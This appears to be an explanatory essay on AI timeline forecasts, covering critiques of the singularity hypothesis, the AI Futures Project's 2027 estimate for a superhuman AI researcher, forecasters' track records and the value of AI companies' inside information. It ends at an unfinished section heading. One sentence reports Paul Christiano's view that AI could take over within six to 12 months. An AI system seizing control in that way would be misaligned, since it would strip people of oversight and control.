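In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Such an extraordinary claim needs very good evidence, and Thorstad argues that Good, Chalmers and their successors never justified their assumptions about growth. Thorstad also sees reasons to expect the opposite: ideas get harder to find, the slowest part of a process holds back the rest, and physical resources are limited.

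Intelligence may also grow much more slowly than whatever produces it. An Effective Altruism Forum summary of the paper gives the example of computer chips, which hold 33 million times as many transistors as they did 50 years ago. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would now be 33 million times more intelligent.

Chalmers argued for the key premise by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Turing was only somewhat better at design, yet his work led to the computer, while an average person designs nothing of comparable importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation at one point on the scale of ability. It may show that a little more ability made a big difference there, but it can't show that the same will be true for machines far above the human level.

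Thorstad is right about that, and the 1965 and 2010 arguments don't answer the objection. The modern argument relies on estimates of $r$ instead of Turing, and these measure the right thing, though badly. It also uses $\beta$ to account for the difficulty of finding ideas. Economists find strong diminishing returns in farming and semiconductors too, but AI research might differ because its product, unlike a better crop, can do the research.

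The claim that intelligence would grow slowly is better supported. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, making software 1,000 times more efficient would add about 45 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a little over three years of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. A very large gain in efficiency could therefore produce a much smaller change in what AI can do.

Three years of progress within a few months would still be an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it. *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to Thorstad and other critics, similarly separates a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. Thorstad's objections are therefore a good reason to doubt predictions of machines with unlimited intelligence, but a weaker reason to expect progress to stay slow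 enough for governments and companies to follow.

### From METR's estimate to a date in 2027

The AI Futures Project's November 2026 update turned METR's assessment of Anthropic into a date for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). METR had estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Simple division gives the same figure. Without AI's 80% of the increase, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, and

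$$\frac{2}{1.2} \approx 1.7.$$

The result depends on METR's two inputs, which are how much the pace has risen and how much of that increase AI caused. If the pace has risen only 1.3-fold, the low end of what METR would have found unsurprising, AI's contribution is about 1.2-fold. If the pace has doubled but AI caused just half of the increase, AI's contribution is about 1.3-fold.

A 1.7-fold acceleration surprised the group. Three months earlier, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that the group's forecast dates had barely changed. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November.

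The reason is probably how the model treats partial automation. The model is built around a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. When the AI Futures Project introduced the model in December 2025, it forecast fully automated coding three to five years later than it had before. Much of that delay came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. If METR is right, partial automation helps a great deal. The AI Futures Project's first suggested explanation for its error also concerns coding by AI that is close to the milestone, but it calls the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion.

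Other forecasters had made the same mistake. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was less surprised, because six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

When a model gives an outcome less than a 4% chance and someone reports that outcome, either the model or the report could be wrong. The group trusted METR's report and changed its forecast. That was reasonable because METR had seen internal data and the model's settings were partly guesses, but anyone who can't see the data has less reason to trust METR over the model.

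The group then estimated the arrival of SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for SAR | What readers must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | METR's estimate of the recent pace |
| Extend the uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 | Staff's judgment of their own speed |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that Claude automates | Late 2027 | Anthropic's ratings of its own work |
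| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 | METR's estimate or staff reports |
| A toy model by Tom Davidson of Forethought | Some time in 2027 | That a software explosion will happen |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) | METR's estimates of the pace and of AI's share |

The six dates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Most of them depend on what METR or Anthropic's staff reported about one company, and Davidson's model assumes that an explosion is possible. However, the simple extrapolations leave out any further speed-up from automation, which would make their dates earlier. The group also thinks an exponential may underestimate uplift, though the staff reports it is based on may be too optimistic.

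The February date comes from the least reliable method. The group kept only the simulated runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November. In Kokotajlo's version, this left fewer than one run in 25, and those runs are unusual in other ways too. In a typical one, AI already has the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Public tests, such as Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own staff's work, give little support for this, although companies' unreleased models may be better. When the group also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the predicted date moved later.

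After weighing all this, each of the forecasters expected SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They acknowledged possible modelling errors but thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

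Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He warned that when growth is exponential, small differences in acceleration dramatically change the dates.

Readers can rerun the model, but they can't check METR's reasons for its 80% figure or for concluding that no bottleneck was likely to stop further acceleration, because Anthropic redacted them. Bottlenecks matter most to whether growth would run away, since a shortage of chips for experiments is enough to make growth fade after an initial burst. Cunningham and colleagues have asked companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. They found almost no public data on the last of these.

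## What do forecasters expect, and how accurate have they been?

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a small group with unusually early dates, now expect AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027. Larger groups, all surveyed before METR's November report on Anthropic, have given dates from about 2030 to the next century.

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. LEAP's AGI forecasts from April and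 May 2026 appear in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Anyone can post a forecast on the website Metaculus, where Sarma and colleagues report that the estimated time until AGI had fallen from about 50 years to about five by 2025. The AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, surveyed 421 people, mostly its own followers, on what would happen in 2025.

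| Who | When they answered | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | Machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
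| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus | 2025 | Several definitions of AGI, some of them including robotics | About 2030 |
| AI Digest survey | Around the start of 2025 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2030 |

### Two answers 69 years apart

The first two rows come from the same survey but contradict each other. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. Sarma and colleagues say the gap exists because full automation of labour also requires economic deployment. But the survey question was only whether machines "could be built" to do each job. Perhaps people take "occupation" to mean a whole job with its responsibilities, and "task" to mean something a chatbot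 might do.

A second wording choice changed the answers. AI Impacts asked half of the researchers by what year a milestone would have a given chance of happening, and asked the other half how likely it was to happen by a given year. The median answers were as follows.

| Milestone | When will the chance reach 50%? | What is the chance by a given date? |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | In 20 years | 30% in 20 years, 50% in 40 years |
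| Any occupation | In 70 years | 2% in 20 years, 10% in 50 years |

A journalist could therefore accurately report that researchers give machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task within either 20 years or 40. AI Impacts later published a reanalysis that combined all four sets of answers and gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The researchers disagreed widely about 2048, with a quarter putting the chance below 1% and another quarter putting it above 60%. According to the reanalysis, people have quoted the earlier "tasks" date far more often than the "occupations" date.

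The dates have moved earlier, though not steadily. The aggregate date for "every task" was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in 2022, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). ChatGPT came out a few months later, and the date in the next survey was 2047. The median answer for "any occupation" fell from 100 years in the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), to 70 years in 2023. The newest survey dates from December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in 2026. Its title, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, suggests that expectations have moved earlier again.

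### What LEAP's 2050 means

Under LEAP's definition, an AGI system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. It must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

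It is easy to misread 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is more likely than not. The date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including it, the chance by 2050 is

$$0.8 \times 50\% = 40\%,$$

and it reaches 50% only around 2057. This is approximate, because median answers to separate questions don't have to fit together. The panel might also take a few years to agree that a system qualifies, so the same experts may expect the system itself somewhat earlier.

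Another LEAP result is disputed. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress, leaving 49% for a moderate scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected to how the question made panellists choose between three scenarios, and thought the institute had probably misreported the answers.

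The objection is a good one, because choosing the closest of three descriptions is different from giving the probability that a description will come true. Someone who expects AI to outcompete every software engineer but cure nothing might still find "rapid" the closest. Someone who expects less than the slow scenario, in which AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform anything, has no option that fits. The figure could also understate what experts expect. If each of the four feats had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be only 24%, so an expert could give the whole scenario 23% while thinking that each part of it was likely. We can therefore learn very little from the figure about when these experts expect AGI.

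### Predicting next year's scores

Few AGI forecasts have reached their target dates, but many of the same people have predicted test scores and revenue. Epoch AI compared the AI Digest survey's median forecasts with actual results at the end of 2025. Some of the starting scores rose while the survey was open, when OpenAI announced its o3 model.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
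|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning problems, where a human expert scores 1 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: faults in real software | 55% (72% with o3) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard maths problems | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
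| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most of the tests, though they were too high on one. Their biggest miss was revenue. Part of that error came from an outdated starting figure, since the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew 4.8-fold.

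LEAP's panel did much worse on FrontierMath. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Todd, who is also a LEAP panellist, predicted in August 2025 that the best score would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more bullish than most of the panel. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest's readers had predicted the 2025 score almost exactly, more than six months before Todd's forecast. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%, well above the panel's average, but models reached 53% a year before then.

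Todd gives two reasons for these errors. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress of the previous few months would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated how steady progress looks on a test with low scores. If scores double at regular intervals, they rise from 10% to 20%, not just to 12%, in the time they took to rise from 2% to 4%.

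LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizons suggest that the panel was also following the old trend. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest task that any model could do with 80% success took people 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is

$$\log_2 \frac{3.4}{1.5} \approx 1.2 \text{ doublings}$$

in a little over eight months, or one doubling every seven months, which matches METR's original estimate and not its newer one of about four. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos. The public's forecast of 3 hours for the end of the year had already come true, and the experts and superforecasters were only about 20 minutes ahead.

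The experts' longer forecast is hard to reconcile with their shorter one. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, while the superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037. But going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 doublings, which would happen in autumn 2027 at the slow pace the experts themselves expected. Either they expected progress to slow sharply after that, or they answered the two questions without checking one against the other.

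### A Millennium problem 28 years early

Forecasters' largest error was in mathematics. Todd reports that the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published its solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, less than two years after the survey.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because solving hard problems with known answers seemed very different from having new insights. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress. When Schmidt predicted it in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

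None of these forecasts ruled out a solution in 2026. If the researchers thought the problem was equally likely to be solved in any given year while it remained open, a median of 2054 implies about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026. On the same assumption, LEAP's forecast implies about 7%. Events with a 4% chance do happen, so a single surprise would be weak evidence that the researchers were badly calibrated. But a second Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved in November, and most of the benchmark forecasts that missed also underestimated progress.

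These misses should not count as separate mistakes, because anyone who expected the acceleration of late 2024 to fade would have been wrong about mathematics, programming and time horizons together. The record is good evidence that most forecasters underestimated this acceleration, but weaker evidence that they always underestimate AI, because they have been tested on only one such period.

### Company leaders

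Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What the leaders predicted for the next six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. Todd has a stake in this ranking, having argued since March 2025 that AGI could well arrive by 2030, and also chose which forecasts to compare. However, Todd counts his own forecasts among those that underestimated progress.

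AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) makes leaders look much worse. By September 2026 this website had settled five of the 11 public predictions on its list, and only one had come true: that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four failed:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
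- Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The two records are easier to reconcile if late predictions are counted separately from failed ones. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's new code in September 2026, so Amodei's prediction came true at the company about nine months late, though it has not come true for the world's code. Altman's prediction was at most a little early, because programmers were handing whole projects to agents by the start of 2026. Musk's prediction is still false a year after its deadline, because even the best models can't do a small research group's office work as well as an employee.

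A short list of famous predictions is a poor measure of anyone's accuracy. The Ledger says it logs the "loudest" ones, and cautious forecasts that come true rarely get much attention. Five is also a very small sample. Someone whose predictions come true half the time has about a 19% chance of getting at most one right out of five.

Even if Todd's rule of thumb is right, it leaves much doubt about when AGI will arrive. In January 2025, when Amodei gave 2026 or 2027 as the most likely date for AI smarter than almost all humans, the end of 2027 was almost three years away. If long forecasts, like short ones, take one to three times as long as predicted to come true, the date could be as late as the end of 2033. Leaders may also know things about their unreleased models that justify an earlier date, but we can't tell from their public record how much that knowledge improves their forecasts.

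### Scoring AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI automating AI research and then improving very quickly. It has been one of the more accurate forecasts, although many readers took it as hype when it came out. In the scenario, the largest AI company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Todd reports that Anthropic's actual figure that month was about $65 billion.

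The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, estimates that events overall have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, something the scenario places in April 2027, two years after publication, would happen between about July 2027 and February 2028. Some delay was to be expected, because the scenario followed its authors' most likely dates, which were earlier than their medians. The project is assessing its own work, but much of what the estimate covers is public and other people can repeat the exercise.

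In November, Lifland and colleagues reported that AI was speeding up AI research by an amount that the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. This is a weaker success than the revenue forecast because it depends on METR's estimate for Anthropic, but it concerns the most important part of the scenario. The early chapters mostly describe better products and larger companies, which many people expected. The later chapters depend on AI progress speeding up further AI research, and hardly any of what they predict was due to happen by now.

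### From test scores to AGI dates

According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Digest's forecasters were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for human-level AI was 2030. Their accuracy on benchmarks may not carry over to the 2030 forecast.

Epoch AI compared forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The second group did slightly better, by a margin small enough to be chance. Their accuracy over a year of benchmark results therefore didn't distinguish people who expected AGI within five years from people who expected it later.

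People can agree about future benchmark scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had a median AGI date of around 2031 at the time, while Ege Erdil argued for a date decades away. Epoch says a crucial difference between them is how far they trust benchmarks as a measure of progress towards AGI. If people on both sides predict 40% on FrontierMath, a score of 40% is equally likely under either view (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it gives nobody a reason to switch.

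Measures of usefulness might separate the two views better. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once said that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. Revenue is evidence against his claim about usefulness. Superforecasters on LEAP expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July. AI also assisted with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, more than the 4% most LEAP panellists had expected. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and short and long timelines differ most on those effects.

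The forecasting record is evidence against late AGI dates that assume slow progress on benchmarks. LEAP's experts gave their median date of 2050 in the same survey in which they underestimated time horizons, so they have reason to move that date earlier. Someone who already expected high scores, but thinks AGI is decades away because tests leave out most of what makes work difficult, has much less reason to change their forecast.

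### Who has changed their mind

Several well-known people brought their forecasts forward sharply after METR's report on Anthropic, though many sceptics have not changed theirs. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Patel, who argued in June 2025 that AGI was not imminent, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

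Some forecasts have also moved in the other direction. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. LEAP asked its panel in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 how large an impact AI will have by 2040. It used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Over those nine months, 15% of the panellists who answered both times raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and the rest stayed within one level.

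The average expert's answer rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. The average superforecaster's answer rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, which fits Todd's finding that superforecasters had underestimated AI most. The panel is a better guide to expert opinion than a list of prominent people who have changed their minds, because people whose views stay the same rarely announce it. But the panellists gave their second answers in May at the latest, before AI had solved a Millennium problem and six months before METR reported on Anthropic.

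## What do people inside AI companies know that others do not?

METR's report on Anthropic changed several well-known forecasts, although the public can't see most of the evidence behind it. AI companies' undisclosed evidence about when AGI might arrive includes test scores for unreleased models, unpublished training methods, and the results of expensive experiments that failed. The companies also have records of how much AI helps their own staff, and plans for what to train next and how much computing power to use.

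Some of this evidence would make AGI look further away. Companies rarely announce failures, so outsiders may keep expecting a method to work long after the people who tried it have given up.

### Seeing 2.5 months ahead

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (May 2026), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research estimated how useful inside information is. He thinks having the private information that an employee of a leading company such as OpenAI or Anthropic normally gets would be as useful to him as seeing now everything he would know 2.5 months later. The company staff he asked gave a similar median answer, but he isn't very sure of his estimate and would like someone to do a proper survey.

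The estimate applies to an unusually well-informed outsider. Shlegeris talks to researchers at the leading companies all the time, hears the industry's rumours and occasionally receives what looks like leaked information. Someone who follows AI only through newspapers would learn much more from a job at OpenAI than Shlegeris would, so their $n$ would be larger.

His question was also about information that helps make AI go well, rather than information that helps predict when AGI will arrive. He thinks the most important private information concerns safety, such as how companies train a model's character and deal with misbehaviour. Early knowledge of what new models can do comes second, and technical advances come last. These two matter more for timelines, but he thinks employees' advantage in both is fairly small. Companies now release most models soon after finishing them. Open-weight models,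 which anyone can download and run, are not far behind the best closed ones, which suggests to him that the leading companies don't have many valuable secrets.

The argument from open-weight models is weaker than it looks. Epoch AI found that open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 4 months on its Capabilities Index since January 2026, but in October it put the gap in hacking ability at 6 to 7 months. *How far behind are open models* found a gap of 8 to 10 months on benchmarks with private questions, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones. Shlegeris acknowledges that open-weight developers probably also train on the output of closed models, so they can catch up without discovering the methods themselves. One commenter on his post had the impression that companies have kept many trade secrets from the public, though these spread more easily between companies.

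Shlegeris expects the 2.5-month gap to shrink at first, because competition pushes companies to release models quickly. It could then grow much larger if one company pulls ahead, perhaps because AI is speeding up its research. That company would be under less pressure to release its best models and could keep them for its own research. It might sell finished products that reveal little about the underlying model, and outsiders might stop hearing rumours.

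Each month would also bring more progress. Scores on Epoch's index have recently risen by 14 points a year, or about 3 points in 2.5 months. At ten times that pace, they would rise by 29 points in 2.5 months, which is about two years of progress at the present rate. In November 2026 the best released models from Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly tied on the index, so neither company was visibly far ahead, but their unreleased models could be further apart.

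### How long past secrets lasted

AI companies have kept several secrets for much longer than 2.5 months. *Is the scaling race finally on* (2022) gives the dates for Gopher, an early DeepMind language model, and the other delays come from Shlegeris.

| What the company had | When it had it | When the public learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, which matched or surpassed GPT-3 | December 2020 | December 2021 | About 12 months |
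| GPT-4, after pretraining | August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| The reasoning method behind OpenAI's o1 | November 2023 or earlier | September 2024 | At least 10 months |
| Test results for Claude Mythos | 2026 | 2026 | About 1 month |

These are the cases people remember, so they probably overstate the typical delay. A delay matters only if the information would have changed outsiders' forecasts.

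The economist Bryan Caplan would certainly have forecast differently had he known what OpenAI knew. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics exam, he bet $500 in *AI Bet!* that no AI would get As on five of his six latest exams by January 2029. He reasoned that at least 95% of new technologies badly disappoint their promoters. OpenAI had finished pretraining GPT-4 five months earlier. When a reader gave GPT-4 the same exam in March, it got an A. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan admitted that he would have expected a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He was off by about six years, but GPT-4's release corrected his expectations within two months of the bet.

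Other outsiders did much better without access to GPT-4. Matthew Barnett, who then studied AI trends at Epoch AI, took the other side of Caplan's bet. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares summer 2022 predictions of the best score by June 2023 on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. The median prediction on the forecasting site Hypermind was 72.5%. On Metaculus it was 83%, according to a comment on *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Inside information would have corrected a large error on Hypermind but only a small one on Metaculus.

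One forecaster who commented on Steinhardt's article had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months. Another reader wanted insiders to take part because that would make the forecasts more accurate. A third replied that anyone entrusted with a secret has a duty not to trade on it. If the best-informed people follow that rule, public forecasts leave out what those people know.

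OpenAI's reasoning method was only partly secret. In November 2023, Reuters reported that staff had written to the company's board about a discovery they said could threaten humanity (Tong, Dastin and Hu, 2023, *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*). The discovery, known as Q*, could solve grade-school maths problems that weren't in its training data, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery Q star*. A source told The Verge that the board never received such a letter. The alarming rumour and the modest maths result gave outsiders little basis for forecasting.

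OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 (Metz, 2024), and progress on Epoch's index has been faster since then. The old pace was a third to a half of the new one, so anyone who projected it forward would have been 7 to 9 points too low after a year, which is six to eight months of progress at the new pace. OpenAI's staff had a head start in spotting this change, but it was probably shorter than ten months, because in November 2023 they had a promising method but still had to find out how far it would go.

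### A secret that other insiders missed

A language model can improve by having more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, or by training on more text. The computing power it needs is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. In March 2022 DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* reported, from experiments with more than 400 models, that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Each time the number of parameters doubles, the amount of text should double too. DeepMind tested this with a model called Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and four times its training text. Since

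$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 4 = 1,$$

it used the same computing power, and it clearly outperformed Gopher.

Shlegeris reports that people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew about these scaling laws, though he doesn't say for how long. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had hinted at this about half a year earlier, when he told an online meeting in 2021 that GPT-4 probably wouldn't be much larger than GPT-3 but would use much more computing power. He added that people would be surprised by how much AI could improve without more parameters. The Decoder's *OpenAI: First insights into GPT-4 and the possible AI future* reported his remarks from a summary that an attendee had posted and then removed at Altman's request.

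A rumour spread outside OpenAI that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-3. People who believed it were wrong for at least half a year about where progress would come from, and they underestimated what a given amount of computing power could achieve. Some of OpenAI's competitors made the same mistake at great expense, so working at an AI company did not necessarily help. *Is the scaling race finally on* notes that these competitors had spent part of their computing power on models that were too big and had too little training.

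### An unreleased model solves a problem

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number could grow only slightly faster than $n$, with any extra power of $n$ shrinking towards zero. The model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of $n$, with at least

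$$n^{1+\delta}$$

pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. That looks tiny, but because it doesn't shrink as $n$ grows, it is enough to refute the conjecture.

OpenAI had not designed the model specifically for mathematics, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who called the proof the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found "exciting in itself".

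Until the announcement, an outsider could reasonably have believed that AI could not yet solve a prominent open problem on its own. OpenAI hasn't said how long it had known that AI could, but mathematicians needed time to check the proof and write a companion paper before the announcement. Someone who trusted only models they could use themselves would have waited about seven more weeks for evidence, until OpenAI fully released GPT-5.6 Sol and, as Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports, published the model's proof of another long-standing conjecture.

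### Ten problems that weren't open

Seven months before that success, OpenAI staff had made a much weaker result sound historic. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the claim grew over several posts in October 2025. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 was "superhuman at literature search" and had "solved" one of Erdős's problems by finding a solution from 20 years earlier. His colleague Mark Sellke followed with ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

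The list belonged to the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Slashdot. On Bloom's website, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a paper with a solution. Weil deleted the post. In a message quoted by Marcus, Bubeck later said he had been excited about AI helping researchers find and understand existing work, not about new discoveries.

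Bubeck's original post was accurate, and the error came from a senior colleague who repeated the news without its context. Outsiders caught the error within days because the problems and the old papers were public. They couldn't have checked a claim about an unreleased model or the productivity of OpenAI's staff in the same way.

Some critics drew too strong a conclusion from Weil's mistake about what GPT-5 had done. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, saw it as a sign that the company's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier". By the following May, OpenAI had a real solution to a more important Erdős problem, so a reader who had dismissed AI's prospects in mathematics because of the mistake would have been wrong. Bloom, who contributed to the companion paper, gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof had taught mathematicians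 something new about the problem.

An honest hint can also go out of date. At the 2021 meeting Altman said that GPT-4 would handle only text, but OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a model that also accepts images. His remark about GPT-4's size was harder to check, because the report omits the number of parameters, the computing power and the training method, citing competition and safety.

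### What employees can't see

An employee mainly knows their own company's secrets and, like everyone else, has to wait to learn most of what its competitors are doing. Shlegeris says people in the industry are good at tracking rumours about rivals, but they can still miss important things. The quality of V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, surprised most people, including staff at American AI companies.

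Staff don't see everything in their own company either. While OpenAI was developing o1, only employees with clearance for the project could discuss it in shared office space, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing". Shlegeris, an outsider, guesses that a technical employee still learns more than half of what the chief executive knows and he doesn't. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on whether to work at these companies, predicts that the companies will reserve key information for senior researchers and tighten access as the stakes rise. A junior employee who is confident that AGI is near, or that it isn't, may therefore have little more evidence than an outsider.

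Where someone works also affects what they learn. A commenter on Shlegeris's post pointed out that employees can run their own experiments, which teaches them more than reading other people's results. METR's reviewers at Anthropic couldn't run their own experiments on its unreleased models. Another commenter warned that people who believe their company has the secret to some ability may ignore outside research on it.

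A company can know everything about its model and still not know how people will use it. OpenAI had already finished pretraining the much stronger GPT-4 when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, yet ChatGPT's popularity surprised the people who had built it.

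## How far should a forecaster move on evidence no one else can inspect?

Outsiders have to judge AI companies' undisclosed evidence mainly from what other people say about it. Some of these people are reviewers with no stake in the company, and others are staff with reasons to exaggerate or keep quiet. Philosophers have asked whether a report that evidence exists should change anyone's beliefs, and economists have studied what an audience should conclude from what an interested party says or leaves out. Hardly any of this work was about AI, but it fits the problem well.

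### Is evidence of evidence evidence?

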